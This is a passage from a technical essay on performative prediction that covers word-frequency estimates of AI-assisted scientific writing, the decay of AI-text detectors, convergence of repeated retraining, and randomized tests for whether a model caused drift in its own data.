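which is lowest when n = √(cN/k). If withholding the score causes one additional case per 100 patients, k is 0.01. If a model trained on 1,000 held-out patients causes one additional case per 1,000 others, c is 1. A hospital with 10,000 patients should then hold out 1,000 of them, or 10%, while a network with 100,000 should hold out about 3,200, or 3%. Hospitals that share a model can therefore expose a smaller proportion of their patients by pooling their holdout groups, if their patients and usual care are similar.

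The calculation needs estimates of k and c, which a hospital may not have until it has run a trial. It also covers only total harm, not whether a hospital may impose that harm on patients who have not agreed to it. As a compromise, the hospital could withhold scores only for patients close to the treatment cutoff, where doctors are least sure that treatment helps. It would then have to rely on recorded treatments and estimates of their effects for its highest-risk patients.

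## Word counts that estimate how much text AI wrote

Researchers who estimate how much scientific writing involves AI seldom learn whether a given paper's authors used it, because few disclose it. They rely instead on indirect signs, such as a sudden rise in the word "delve". These estimates can lose calibration when developers release models that write differently, or when authors respond to published lists of suspicious words, much as borrowers respond to advice about credit scores.

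### The excess-word calculation

*Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez et al., 2025) studied 15.1 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024. For each word, it extended the trend between 2021 and 2022 to estimate what share of 2024 abstracts would have contained the word without language models. For example, if a word appeared in 4% of abstracts in 2021 and 5% in 2022, its expected share for 2024 is 7%. If the actual share is 12%, the excess is 5 percentage points, so at least 5% of 2024 abstracts went through a language model, provided that nothing else made the word more popular. The true figure is probably higher, because many AI-assisted abstracts don't contain the word.

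"Delves" appeared 28 times as often as expected in 2024, and the share of abstracts containing the much more common word "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected. To raise the lower bound on the share of abstracts AI had processed, Kobak and colleagues counted those with at least one word from a group. The share was 13.6 points higher than expected for a group of 291 rarer words and 13.4 points higher for a separate group of ten common words, including "crucial" and "insights". They averaged the two and concluded that AI had processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts. The figure was about 5% for Britain and Australia and 41% for computational papers from China. Native English speakers may be quicker to notice and remove unnatural words, which could explain some of the gap.

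Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, derive a tighter bound. Let h be the share of human-written texts that contain a word, m the share of AI-assisted texts that contain it, and β the share of texts that are AI-assisted. The observed share is then

q = (1 − β)h + βm, so β = (q − h)/(m − h).

Researchers can't tell from published papers what share of AI-assisted abstracts contain a given word (m), but m can't exceed 1. The AI-assisted share of all abstracts (β) is therefore at least (q − h)/(1 − h), where q is the share of abstracts that contain the word and h is the share expected without AI. In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts against an expected 33%. The 17-point difference is itself a lower bound on β, and the formula raises that bound to 0.17/0.67, or 25%. Holzwarth and colleagues then combine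 enough words that almost every AI-assisted text should contain at least one, which brings m close to 1 and the bound close to the true share.

They applied this to 1.2 million open-access biomedical papers and estimated that 31% of abstracts were AI-assisted in 2024 and 68% in December 2025. In that month, 89% of full papers showed signs of AI somewhere in the text. These figures are high, but more than 70% of respondents to a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley said they used language models for help with writing.

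### Words that became rarer after researchers named them

In March and April 2024, two studies of AI conference reviews and scientific papers listed words that had become suspiciously common, including "intricate", "pivotal", "realm" and "showcasing". In *Human-LLM Coevolution*, Geng and Trotta (2025) tracked such words in 1.29 million abstracts posted from 2018 to 2024 on arXiv, a site for research papers. All four words, along with "delve", began to appear less often in April 2024, while "significant" and "additionally" kept becoming more common. Geng and Trotta had also linked those last two words to ChatGPT that spring, but their paper was cited far less than the other two studies.

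An estimator that uses the old word rates can then be very inaccurate. The invented figures below are for a marker word that once appeared in 1% of human-written abstracts and 21% of AI-assisted ones. The estimate in the last column assumes those rates still hold.

| Situation | Rate in human text | Rate in AI-assisted text | True AI share | Abstracts with the word | Estimated AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
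| When researchers built the estimator | 1% | 21% | 30% | 7.0% | 30% |
| Word becomes rarer in AI-assisted text | 1% | 11% | 40% | 5.0% | 20% |
| People adopt the word themselves | 3% | 21% | 40% | 10.2% | 46% |

In the second row, AI use rises by ten points while the estimate falls by ten. The simple excess would still be a valid lower bound, but it would also fall, from 6 points to 4, wrongly suggesting that AI use had declined.

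### Authors, new models or borrowed vocabulary

Geng and Trotta attribute the words' decline mainly to authors. Another team had attributed it to GPT-4o, but OpenAI released that model in May 2024, after the decline had started. Authors can react faster, since deleting a word from an abstract takes seconds. They also have a reason to avoid these words. Participants in *LLM or Human?* (2026) sometimes inferred AI use from word choice, and the paper warns that merely suspecting AI use can lower readers' judgment of a text's quality.

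The timing is evidence against GPT-4o as the cause, but not against every new model. Anthropic, for instance, released Claude 3 Haiku in March 2024. The contrast between words is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a developer trying to make a model's prose more natural would probably reduce a rare, conspicuous word like "delve" before an ordinary one like "significant". Both explanations therefore predict the pattern that Geng and Trotta found.

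Later evidence shows that the models did change. In *Beyond Via*, Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026) had models released between 2022 and 2025 rewrite 2,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. The newer models no longer used "delve" and "intricate", even though no author edited their output. In real abstracts, "together" became rarer and then rapidly more common, which fits the difference between older and newer models. The 2024 studies did not highlight this word, so publicity is an unlikely cause.

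*An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (Lee, 2026) found a similar turnover in 398,296 Korean abstracts, whose authors had few published word lists to react to. For comparison, Lee had five models write 1,437 abstracts. A Korean model from late 2024 used the words that peaked that year, and those words became less common as newer models arrived.

People may also be picking up the models' vocabulary. Lee cites a study by Yakura and colleagues in which "delve" and similar words abruptly became more common in podcasts and academic talks after ChatGPT's release. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) reports that AI-associated words became more common in news writing while comparable words did not, although journalists may have used AI. Such borrowing can't explain why "delve" declined, but it would make estimates too high, as in the table's last row.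 Lee's data suggest that borrowing isn't the main cause of the Korean shift. Only 7.3% of 2026 abstracts with a newly popular word also contained a plain verb that was going out of use, compared with 12.7% of other abstracts. If authors had picked up new words one at a time, old and new words should appear together more often, though an author who had adopted the whole style could still produce this pattern.

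Several kinds of evidence would separate the explanations:

- Researchers could give every dated model version the same old abstracts to rewrite. A fall in "delve" in this output can't come from authors.
- Volunteers could supply both the model's draft and the abstract they submitted. If the word is in the drafts but not the submissions, authors are removing it.
- Researchers could pair marker words that are equally common, publish one at random from each pair, and track both. A faster fall in the published words would show that publicity matters.
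- Recordings of unscripted speech, or essays from supervised exams, would show whether people use the words without AI.

At present, publicity is a plausible cause of the first decline in April 2024, and new language models better explain the turnover in words since then. The decline is model-caused drift if authors or developers reacted to the published word lists, which act as the prediction model here, and outside drift if developers changed their language models for other reasons.

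### How trained detectors age

Detectors trained on examples of human and AI text judge one document at a time, so their errors affect individual authors. In 2026, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, screened one of its tracks with Pangram, a commercial detector, and rejected 178 submissions (18.4% of the total) without review.

*Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) tests how well detectors work on new models. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite 4,000 abstracts published between 2009 and 2018, and set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of human-written abstracts. When a detector was trained on the version it was tested on, it caught a median of 99.9% of the rewrites. When detectors were trained only on the same company's earlier versions, accuracy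 dropped sharply at particular releases instead of declining steadily with age. These detectors still caught more than 85% of rewrites for 18 of 20 new versions, but only 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Meta's Muse-Glimmer.

Covering every version brought other errors, as the results for Muse-Glimmer show.

| Screening method | Human abstracts flagged | Muse-Glimmer rewrites missed |
|---|---|---|
| Detector trained on Meta's earlier versions | 1% (target) | 96.2% |
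| One detector trained on all 23 versions | 0.8% | 33.8% |
| 23 detectors, any of which can flag a text | 11.9% | 1.4% |
| Pangram 3.3.2 | 0.02% | 79.8% |

Such a collapse also makes a flag weaker evidence of AI use. Suppose 30% of abstracts are AI-assisted, and a detector flags 99% of those and 1% of the rest. About 98% of flagged abstracts are then AI-assisted. If all the AI users switch to a model whose text the detector catches 3.8% of the time, that figure drops to 62%, even though the detector still flags only 1% of the other abstracts. An estimate of AI use would be even further off, because the formula for β, applied to flags instead of marker words, would give 0.9% rather than 30%. Companies release new models whether or not anyone runs a detector, so most of this decay is probably outside drift.

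Newer detectors do very well on text that AI wrote in full. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested Pangram 4.1 and several general-purpose models on 36,427 documents. Pangram and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of fully AI-generated texts. Out of 9,687 human-written English documents, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one. One author works at Pangram Labs, but Nakajima and Mizuno, who don't, also found that an older version made almost no false flags. The high catch rate doesn't show that Pangram has solved the Muse-Glimmer problem, which involved a different version of the detector and a different kind of text.

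Edited text remains harder to classify. In a smaller sample, Claude Fable 5.2 correctly labeled 96.5% of fully AI-written documents but only 81.2% of those in which AI had written up or revised a person's ideas. Some of those revisions changed only about 2% of the words, so whether the result counts as AI prose depends partly on the definition. *SnapJudge* (2026) compared six detectors on passages that AI had polished. The best detected 65% of passages with major polishing and 8% of those with the lightest.

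Human writing changes too. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) reports that one trained detection method classified 2.3% of sentences in human-written abstracts from 2010 as AI-generated, and 15.1% in those from 2020, before ChatGPT existed. Some simpler detectors are unusable on certain groups of authors. *Style as a Confound* (2026) reports that two detectors that score the predictability of each word flagged more than 99% of human-written academic texts by non-native English speakers.

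### Refreshing, withholding and reporting ranges

Researchers can update their word lists and reference texts as models change. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) selected marker words separately for 2024 and 2025, then combined the two sets. Geng, Dong and Poibeau fit a mixture of human writing and output from several models given different instructions. But the estimates depend heavily on the choice of models and instructions. Holzwarth and colleagues cite two studies that each used their own AI-generated reference texts and estimated AI use in computer science abstracts in early 2024 at 35% and 18%.

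Updated detectors also have to cover older models, because the published literature contains text from both old and new ones. In Nakajima and Mizuno's tests, detectors trained on OpenAI's three latest versions caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. A team can get an early warning that a detector may miss a new model's text by comparing word frequencies in that model's output with those of earlier models. Detectors transferred worse between versions whose vocabularies were further apart (rank correlation −0.85). The two largest shifts from a company's earlier versions were at GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer.

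Text from before ChatGPT can be used to check detectors for false alarms. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), an openly available detector flagged 1,593 web pages from a control period before AI text was common. Pangram 4 flagged only 2 of 20,100 such pages, and neither was among the 1,593, so the open detector's flags were almost certainly errors. Old text can't show how human writing has changed since then, and recent text that is certain to be human is hard to find.

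Keeping an indicator secret might stop authors from reacting to it. It would also spare people who naturally use the listed words. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) warns that public discussion of AI markers may stigmatize word choices and harm non-native English speakers. But secrecy doesn't protect against new models. Pangram's customers can't inspect its training data, and version 3.3.2 still missed four-fifths of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Secrecy also prevents outside checks, as it did with the search terms behind Google Flu Trends. A research group could publish its method and results at once, hold back part of its word list, and release that part after a year or two. It could then compare the withheld words with the published ones, as a version of the paired test above.

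A single percentage from any of these methods conveys too much certainty. For Korean abstracts in 2026, Lee's lower bound is 16.1% using the best single word and 33.0% using a set of words, while the method of Holzwarth and colleagues gives 72.1%. Restricting the set to words that clearly reflect style rather than subject matter leaves 14.7 of the 33.0 points. Lee also ran the set method on years before ChatGPT, when the result should have been zero, and got up to 2.9 points.

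Researchers can get a useful range by varying the assumption most likely to have changed. In the invented example, 5% of all abstracts contain the marker word, compared with 1% of those written without AI. If 11% to 21% of AI-assisted abstracts contain it, the estimated share of AI-assisted abstracts runs from 40% down to 20%. The earlier estimate of 30% falls within that range, so these data can't show whether AI use has risen or fallen. Researchers would first have to measure how often current models use the word and how often authors leave it in.

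## What repeated retraining does

When a model loses calibration, developers usually retrain it on recent data. If people respond to the retrained model too, the data change again. With repeated retraining, the model may approach a stable version that further retraining would not change, swing back and forth between versions, or move further from a stable version each time. Even a stable version may be badly calibrated or lead to bad outcomes.

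### Stable and optimal forecasts

In the first section, a credit bureau published a default forecast p, and borrowers defaulted with probability 0.10 + 0.5p. Its first forecast, 10%, led to a default rate of 15%. If the bureau retrains and publishes 15%, lenders raise interest rates again and 17.5% of borrowers default. The next forecasts are 17.5%, 18.75% and 19.4%, and they approach 20%. At a forecast of 20%, the default rate is also 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 20%, so retraining no longer changes the forecast.

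A model with this property is performatively stable. In symbols, θ_PS is stable if it is the θ that minimizes

E ℓ(Z; θ), with Z drawn from D(θ_PS).

The data here stay the same while the developer compares models. A performatively optimal model instead minimizes the performative risk, in which Z comes from D(θ), so each model is scored on the data it would produce. For the bureau, the expected squared error on those data is 0.10 + 0.3p.

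| Forecast | Default rate | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (optimal) | 10% | 0.10 |
| 10% | 15% | 0.13 |
| 20% (stable) | 20% | 0.16 |

The stable forecast is perfectly calibrated, but twice as many borrowers default under it as under the optimal forecast. The optimal forecast is ten points too low and scores well only because it keeps interest rates down. The bureau probably couldn't publish it for long, because lenders who relied on it would lose money and stop trusting the bureau.

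*Performative Prediction made practical*, a post from ICLR Blogposts, uses a retailer's prices to show that a stable price can be far from the one that earns the most. Suppose a shop sells 100 − 10P units at a price of P dollars. It earns the most at $5, when it sells 50 units for $250. But a shop that retrains on last month's sales as if demand were fixed will keep raising its price as long as anyone is buying. The only stable price is $10, at which it sells nothing. *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (2024) also warns that stable solutions can be far from optimal.

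To check whether a model is stable, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner suggest collecting data while it is in use, fitting the best model to those data, and seeing whether the new model performs better than the current one. No similar check exists for optimality, because the current data don't show how people would respond to a different model.

### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues proved in 2020 that retraining converges to a single stable model if

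ρ = Lβ/γ < 1.

- L is the sensitivity, or how far the data distribution moves for a given change in the model's parameters. The distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that cases would have to move to turn one into the other.
- β measures how much a change in a case's data can change the gradient of its loss, which determines how that case pulls on the parameters during training.
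- γ measures how sharply the loss curves upward around its lowest point. With a sharply curved loss, a small change in the data moves the best model only slightly.

When the developer replaces one model with another, the data move by at most L times the change in parameters. This changes the average gradient by at most Lβ times the parameter change, and because of the curvature, the best model moves by at most Lβ/γ times the parameter change. Each round of retraining therefore leaves at most a fraction ρ = Lβ/γ of the distance to the stable model. For the bureau, L is 0.5 because a one-point rise in the forecast raises the default rate by half a point. With squared error, β equals γ, so ρ is 0.5, and the forecast's distance from 20% halves each round, from 10 points to 5 and then 2.5.

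Convergence can be slow when ρ is close to 1. Seven rounds of retraining remove 99% of the initial distance to the limit when ρ is 0.5, but guaranteeing the same reduction takes 44 rounds when ρ is 0.9, or 11 years for a lender that retrains every quarter.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrated the theorem in 2020 with real credit data and simulated applicants, who changed some of their features to improve their scores. Retraining converged within a few rounds when the applicants responded weakly but failed to converge when they responded strongly. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) describes a similar simulation for prediction intervals, ranges meant to contain the outcome a set share of the time, here 90%. When the intervals were calibrated on data from before the applicants responded, the share of outcomes they contained fell well short of 90% as manipulation increased.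 Retraining with fresh calibration data kept that share much closer to 90%, but the intervals became wider and therefore less informative.

### Responses that jump at a threshold

The theorem assumes that a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. This assumption fails when people act on whether a forecast is above or below a cutoff. Suppose a school gives extra help to students whose forecast chance of graduating is below 60%, and the help raises their actual chance from 50% to 75%. If the model forecasts 50%, the students get help and 75% of them graduate. After retraining on that result, the model forecasts 75%, so the next students get no help and only 50% graduate. No single forecast is correct once the school acts on it, so retraining alternates between the two, as it did for the sepsis score with a 20% cutoff.

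Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon argued in the 1950s that a public forecast can come true. They avoided this problem by assuming that the outcome changes continuously with the forecast. On a square with the forecast on one axis and the outcome on the other, an unbroken line from the left edge to the right must cross the diagonal, where the two are equal, but a line with a jump can skip over it. Continuity guarantees that a correct forecast exists, but not that retraining will find it. If the line is steeper than the diagonal where they cross, retraining moves the forecast away from the crossing.

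A jump can also create several stable models. Suppose a lender charges a higher interest rate when the forecast default risk is above 15%, and 18% of borrowers default at the higher rate but only 12% at the lower one. Forecasts of 12% and 18% are then both stable and perfectly calibrated. A bureau that started at 16% would retrain to 18% and stay there, and its data would not show that the same borrowers would have defaulted a third less often at the lower rate.

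Such cutoffs are common in medicine and education. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) cite evidence from Wisconsin public schools that a student's chance of graduating jumps at the cutoff for receiving help. They also point out that the theorem requires the loss to have enough curvature on every individual case, and that two of the most common losses, squared error for linear models and the logistic loss, don't meet this requirement unless the developer adds a penalty on large parameters.

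### Strong feedback and the stable signal

On many platforms, a model's influence is too large for the theorem to apply. In July 2026, Hardt, in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, showed that retraining can still converge if part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model. He assumes that the average outcome for an item with features x is

αf*(x) + βh(x),

where h is the model in use and f* is the stable signal, such as a video's quality. α is the weight of that signal, and β is now the strength of the model's influence rather than the quantity in the earlier theorem. The developer minimizes squared error plus a penalty of δ times the squared prediction, which favors smaller predictions. The next model is then

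f_new(x) = (αf*(x) + βf_old(x)) / (1 + δ).

Each round multiplies the distance from the fixed point by β/(1 + δ), so retraining converges when |β| < 1 + δ. A large enough penalty therefore makes retraining converge however strong the feedback is. The fixed point is αf*/(1 + δ − β).

Suppose α = 1, β = 2 and f* = 10 minutes of watch time for a video. The table starts with a prediction of 10 minutes and compares two cases, retraining without a penalty and retraining with δ = 3.

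| Round | Prediction, no penalty | Average watch time | Prediction, δ = 3 | Average watch time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| 2 | 30 | 70 | 7.5 | 25 |
| 3 | 70 | 150 | 6.25 | 22.5 |
| 4 | 150 | 310 | 5.6 | 21.25 |
| Limit | none | none | 5 | 20 |

Without the penalty, retraining raises the predictions until the assumed response is no longer realistic. The only stable prediction would be 10/(1 − 2) = −10 minutes, which is impossible, and retraining would move away from it. With the penalty, the model settles at a prediction of 5 minutes, only a quarter of the 20 minutes people actually watch. This prediction is stable because retraining with the same penalty returns the same model.

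The miscalibration is easy to correct, because at the fixed point the average outcome is always 1 + δ times the prediction. The platform can multiply 5 by 4 to get a calibrated forecast of 20 minutes, for example to tell advertisers how long people will watch. But it must still use 5 to decide how prominently to display the video. If it used 20 instead, the average watch time would rise to 10 + 2 × 20 = 50 minutes, and the forecast of 20 would be wrong.

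Retraining does preserve the order of the videos. One with f* = 20 would settle at 10, twice the prediction for the first. Hardt argues that even if clicks depend 90% on display ranking and only 10% on quality, retraining will eventually settle on quality. For systems that need only a ranking, he proves that developers can replace the penalty with normalization, rescaling all the predictions to a fixed overall size after each round. This works for any positive β, but when display ranking has 90% of the influence, a measure of the remaining error is guaranteed to shrink by only a tenth per round.

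Hardt's model assumes that a smaller lead has a smaller effect. The earlier example of two equally good videos breaks this assumption, because the platform gave video A the top position however small its lead, so one lucky click gave it a lasting advantage. Many platforms sort items by predicted engagement, so Hardt's conclusion may not hold for them. The ranking can also be wrong if the model influences some items more than others. With the same penalty, a video with f* = 8 and β = 3 would settle at 8/(1 + 3 − 3) = 8, above the better video at 5.

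### Estimating the feedback from two retrainings

Under Hardt's assumptions, each change in the prediction is the previous change multiplied by b = β/(1 + δ). Three successive versions of a model are therefore enough to reveal β. In the table, the penalized predictions are 10, 7.5 and 6.25. The changes are −2.5 and −1.25, so b is 0.5 and β is 4 × 0.5 = 2. The stable signal follows from

αf* = (1 + δ)(f₂ − b f₁) = 4 × (7.5 − 0.5 × 10) = 10.

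The method also works when retraining diverges. The unpenalized predictions of 10, 30 and 70 change by 20 and then 40, so β is again 2. The credit bureau's forecasts of 10%, 15% and 17.5% give b = 0.5 and a signal of 15% − 0.5 × 10% = 10%, so the bureau could publish the stable forecast of 10%/(1 − 0.5) = 20% immediately instead of retraining until its forecasts converge.

These calculations treat each default rate as exact. With 1,000 loans per round, the 2.5-point change between the second and third forecasts has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the estimate of β would be nearly useless. With 100,000 loans, the standard error falls to 0.16 points.

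More data won't help if conditions outside the model change between rounds. Suppose a recession adds three points to the default rate after the bureau publishes 15%. The rate is then 20.5% instead of 17.5%, and the forecasts are 10%, 15% and 20.5%. The changes of 5 and 5.5 points give b = 1.1, from which the developer would wrongly conclude that retraining will never converge. Hardt shows that when the signal or the feedback varies over time, the developer can't isolate β from the ratio of successive changes without further assumptions about how they vary.

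### Retraining while the world changes

Lee and Zrnic analyze retraining when both kinds of drift occur together. In their formula from the first section, a share α_t of the data comes from a distribution that the model doesn't affect. Each round of retraining leaves at most (1 − α_t)ρ of the distance to that round's stable model. If ρ is 1.5 and 40% of the data are unaffected, this factor is 0.9 and retraining converges, although it might not if the model affected all the data.

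This helps only if the unaffected part stays roughly the same. When it changes, the stable model changes too, and retraining lags. Lee and Zrnic show that the total extra loss from this lag is at most a multiple of the starting distance plus the total distance that the stable model moves.

Suppose 60% of borrowers respond to the bureau's forecast as before and 40% ignore it. The second group defaults at 10% in good years and 30% in bad years, and the two kinds of year alternate. The overall default rate is

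0.6 × (0.10 + 0.5p) + 0.4 × (10% or 30%).

If the bureau retrains every year, it eventually forecasts 16.9% in each bad year, when 23.1% of borrowers default, and 23.1% in each good year, when 16.9% default. Every forecast is then 6.2 points off, because it matches the previous year's default rate. If the bureau published 20% every year, the error would be only 4 points. Retraining would do better if bad conditions lasted several years, because the forecast would have time to move closer to the actual default rate.

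Lee and Zrnic found the same pattern in a simulation based on the credit records of 30,000 people. When the unaffected group changed at random every round, retraining stayed closer to the stable model if that group's share shrank quickly, but when the group stayed the same, retraining did better if its share remained large. A developer should therefore find out how quickly outside conditions change before deciding to retrain more often.

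### One stable model or a mixture

When ρ is above 1, retraining may not reach a stable model even if one exists. Other methods are also unlikely to find one efficiently in every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding a stable model is PPAD-complete even when ρ is only slightly above 1. This makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies that no player would gain by changing alone) in a general game, and computer scientists know of no efficient method for that. The result holds even when the loss is quadratic and the data shift linearly with the parameters.

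The video example seems easier because it has a single prediction with no limits on its value. When many parameters affect one another and each is restricted to a range such as 0 to 1, a method must also work out which ones end up at their limits. A larger penalty can bring ρ below 1, but Anagnostides and colleagues warn that it may eliminate the meaningful equilibria. In the video example, the larger penalty replaced a stable prediction of −10 with one of 5. The paper's hardness result concerns the worst cases, so it doesn't show that a particular credit model would be difficult to stabilize.

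Farina and Perdomo avoid the problem by allowing a mixture, in which the developer picks a model at random for each prediction. A mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produced. They prove that a "no-regret" algorithm can find such mixtures for any response, including one that jumps at a threshold. The algorithm's average regret is the amount by which its average loss exceeds that of the best single model chosen in hindsight, and it shrinks toward zero over many rounds. If the developer saves all T versions that the algorithm produces and picks among them with equal probability, the mixture is stable to within the average regret.

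Retraining on all past data, not just the latest, is a no-regret algorithm under suitable conditions. In the school example, with equal numbers of students each year, it gives forecasts of 50%, 75%, 62.5%, 58.3%, 62.5% and 60%, and later forecasts converge to 60%. The forecast is below the cutoff about 40% of the time, so over many years 60% of students graduate.

That average hides a serious calibration error. Students with forecasts just below 60% get help and 75% of them graduate, compared with only 50% of students with forecasts at 60% or just above, who don't get help. A calibration curve that grouped these forecasts would show almost no error, even though no forecast matched the graduation rate of the students who received it. If the school drew a version at random for each student, chance would also decide which of two equally at-risk students got help. Stability in this sense removes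 the incentive to retrain, but making each forecast reliable requires a different method.

Finding a mixture this way can take many deployments, and each one means releasing a model and waiting for people to respond. A later paper, Farina and Perdomo's *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), reduces the number to roughly

d log(1/ε),

where d is the number of parameters and ε is how far the mixture may be from exact stability. After each deployment, the method uses the average gradient to rule out part of the remaining range of models. It then calculates how much weight to give each model it has tried. For a model with 10 parameters and ε = 0.001, the formula gives about 70 deployments, leaving out constants and smaller factors. The earlier guarantee for gradient descent grows as 1/ε², or a million. When high accuracy is required, no method can do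 much better than the new one in the worst case.

Farina and Perdomo note that a large platform might deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year, so 70 deployments could still take about two years. The guarantee also requires a convex loss, for which every local minimum is also a global minimum. Neural networks generally don't have a convex loss, and without one even an approximately stable mixture may not exist. When ρ is at most 1, the developer can average the parameters of the mixture that the new method finds to get one stable model. This works even when ρ is exactly 1, where the original convergence theorem gives no guarantee.

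### Language models trained on their own output

Text written by language models ends up in the data that developers use to train later ones. For a language model, the predictions are probabilities for the next word, and calibration means that they match how often each word follows in human text. Hardt treats human text as the stable signal. If a share λ of the training data comes from the latest model and the rest is fresh human text, the next model's probabilities are

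P_new = (1 − λ)P* + λP_old,

where P* stands for the probabilities in human text. Each round multiplies the error by λ. With 90% generated text, seven rounds halve the error and 22 rounds reduce it to a tenth. With only generated text, λ is 1 and the model never changes, so any error it started with remains.

Keeping all the old data makes this correction much slower. If each round adds nine parts of generated text to one part of human text, the error eventually falls in proportion to t^(−0.1), where t is the number of rounds, so halving it takes about 1,000 times as many rounds. The slow correction matters less if the first model was trained on human text and had little error.

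These findings are more encouraging than those from research on model collapse. Hardt cites work by Shumailov, Alemohammad and others in which models repeatedly trained on generated text lost part of the range of human language or degenerated in other ways. The results differ partly because he assumes that each model has unlimited data and fits it perfectly. Real training sets are finite, so rare words can disappear by chance. If a word makes up one in 10,000 words of human text, a generated sample of 10,000 words has about a 37% chance of missing it. A model that only copied the frequencies in that sample would never produce the word again, and neither would models trained only on its output. Fresh human text can bring the word back. Keeping the original data prevents the loss, which may justify the slower correction. Hardt also cites studies in which fresh or accumulated real data stabilized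 training.

His result also assumes that developers have a supply of text that models haven't influenced. Evidence from scientific abstracts suggests such text is becoming harder to find. If the new text is partly AI-written, the models will converge to the probabilities in that mixture, and a calibration check against the same text won't reveal how these differ from the probabilities in text that models haven't influenced.

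## Testing whether the model caused the change

Whether retraining eventually produces a stable model depends on how strongly people respond to the model, but a developer often doesn't know whether they respond at all. If defaults rise after a lender deploys a new model, the model or a recession could be the cause. To tell which, the developer has to compare cases that received different predictions but are otherwise alike. The developer can create such cases by assigning predictions at random, or look for them in existing records.

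### Why a drift alarm can't name a cause

A drift detector compares recent data with older data and raises an alarm when the two differ by more than chance would explain. In *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026) point out that changes with different causes can look identical in the joint distribution of features and outcomes. In one of their examples, sicker patients are more likely to get a treatment and less likely to recover. If the mix of mild and severe cases shifts, the statistical link between treatment and recovery changes, even though the treatment works as well as before. A hospital that did not record severity could easily conclude that the treatment had become less effective.

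A detector's alarm may not even reflect a real change. According to *The Window Dilemma* (2026), an alarm shows at most that the samples the detector compared looked different, and often there is no feasible way to check whether anything really changed. Better performance after adding a detector doesn't prove that its alarms were right, because detectors that raise more alarms tend to perform better, up to a point.

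Some detectors also miss model-caused drift. Gower-Winter and colleagues tested two common ones on simulated data in which correct predictions attracted more cases of the same kind. DDM, which tracks a model's error rate, detected nothing, because this feedback can make errors rarer. ADWIN, which tracks the features, detected all but the weakest feedback when paired with a simple model. But it would have reacted the same way to drift the model didn't cause, as the calibration charts for untreated patients do.

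### What to record

To find the cause, a developer needs four facts about every case: the model version, the prediction shown, the decision taken and the outcome. The version and the prediction matter because the model has already influenced the relationship between features and outcomes. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang argue in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* that without recorded predictions, nobody can work out from past data how outcomes would change under a new model. The developer needs the decision to check whether anyone acted on the prediction. If the prediction or the decision was partly random, the developer should also record the probability with which it was chosen.

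One of these records is missing for Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System. From 2012 to 2023, the state's education department estimated each middle school student's chance of graduating from high school on time and published the scores on a website for school staff. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, obtained the models, predictions and graduation records. They also had login data, though only from 2018 to 2021, which showed that about two-thirds of districts visited the site at least once a year. But according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), nobody had systematically recorded what schools did for the students. Even if graduation rates had clearly risen, researchers could not have told whether tutoring, counseling or something else was responsible.

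### Assigning predictions at random

Comparing people whom a model labels high-risk with people it labels low-risk can't show whether the labels matter, because the first group would do worse anyway. Gower-Winter and Krempl therefore propose assigning the labels by chance, before the model goes into use:

1. For each case, choose the prediction by a coin flip, ignoring the person's features.
2. Let people act on the prediction as they normally would, and record the outcome.
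3. Compare the outcome rates of the two groups with a chi-squared test, which shows whether the gap is larger than chance would usually produce.

A recession during the test would affect both groups, so it could not by itself create a gap between them. Gower-Winter and Krempl estimate the number of cases needed in each group as

N = χ² × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²],

where a and b are the outcome rates in the two groups and χ² is 3.841 for a 5% false-alarm rate. Suppose 10% of borrowers default when lenders see a low-risk prediction and 15% when they see a high-risk one. The formula gives 3.841 × 0.4375 / 0.005, or about 336 borrowers per group.

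Groups of 336 borrowers are too small for a reliable test. The formula sets the test statistic for the expected results equal to the value needed for significance. At this group size, the observed gap must therefore be about five points to count as significant, which is the same size as the true gap. Chance will make the observed gap smaller than that about half the time, and the test will then miss the effect. Researchers usually plan for an 80% chance of detecting an effect, called 80% power. This requires the true gap to be about 2.8 standard errors instead of 1.96, which takes roughly twice as many borrowers.

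| Outcome rates | Cases per group, Gower-Winter and Krempl's formula | Cases per group, 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 30% | 31 | 62 |
| 10% and 15% | 336 | 686 |
| 10% and 12.5% | 1,227 | 2,507 |
| 10% and 11% | 7,219 | 14,751 |

Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for effects too small to detect with the cases available. A lender with 1,000 borrowers per group and a 10% default rate would probably miss an effect much smaller than four percentage points.

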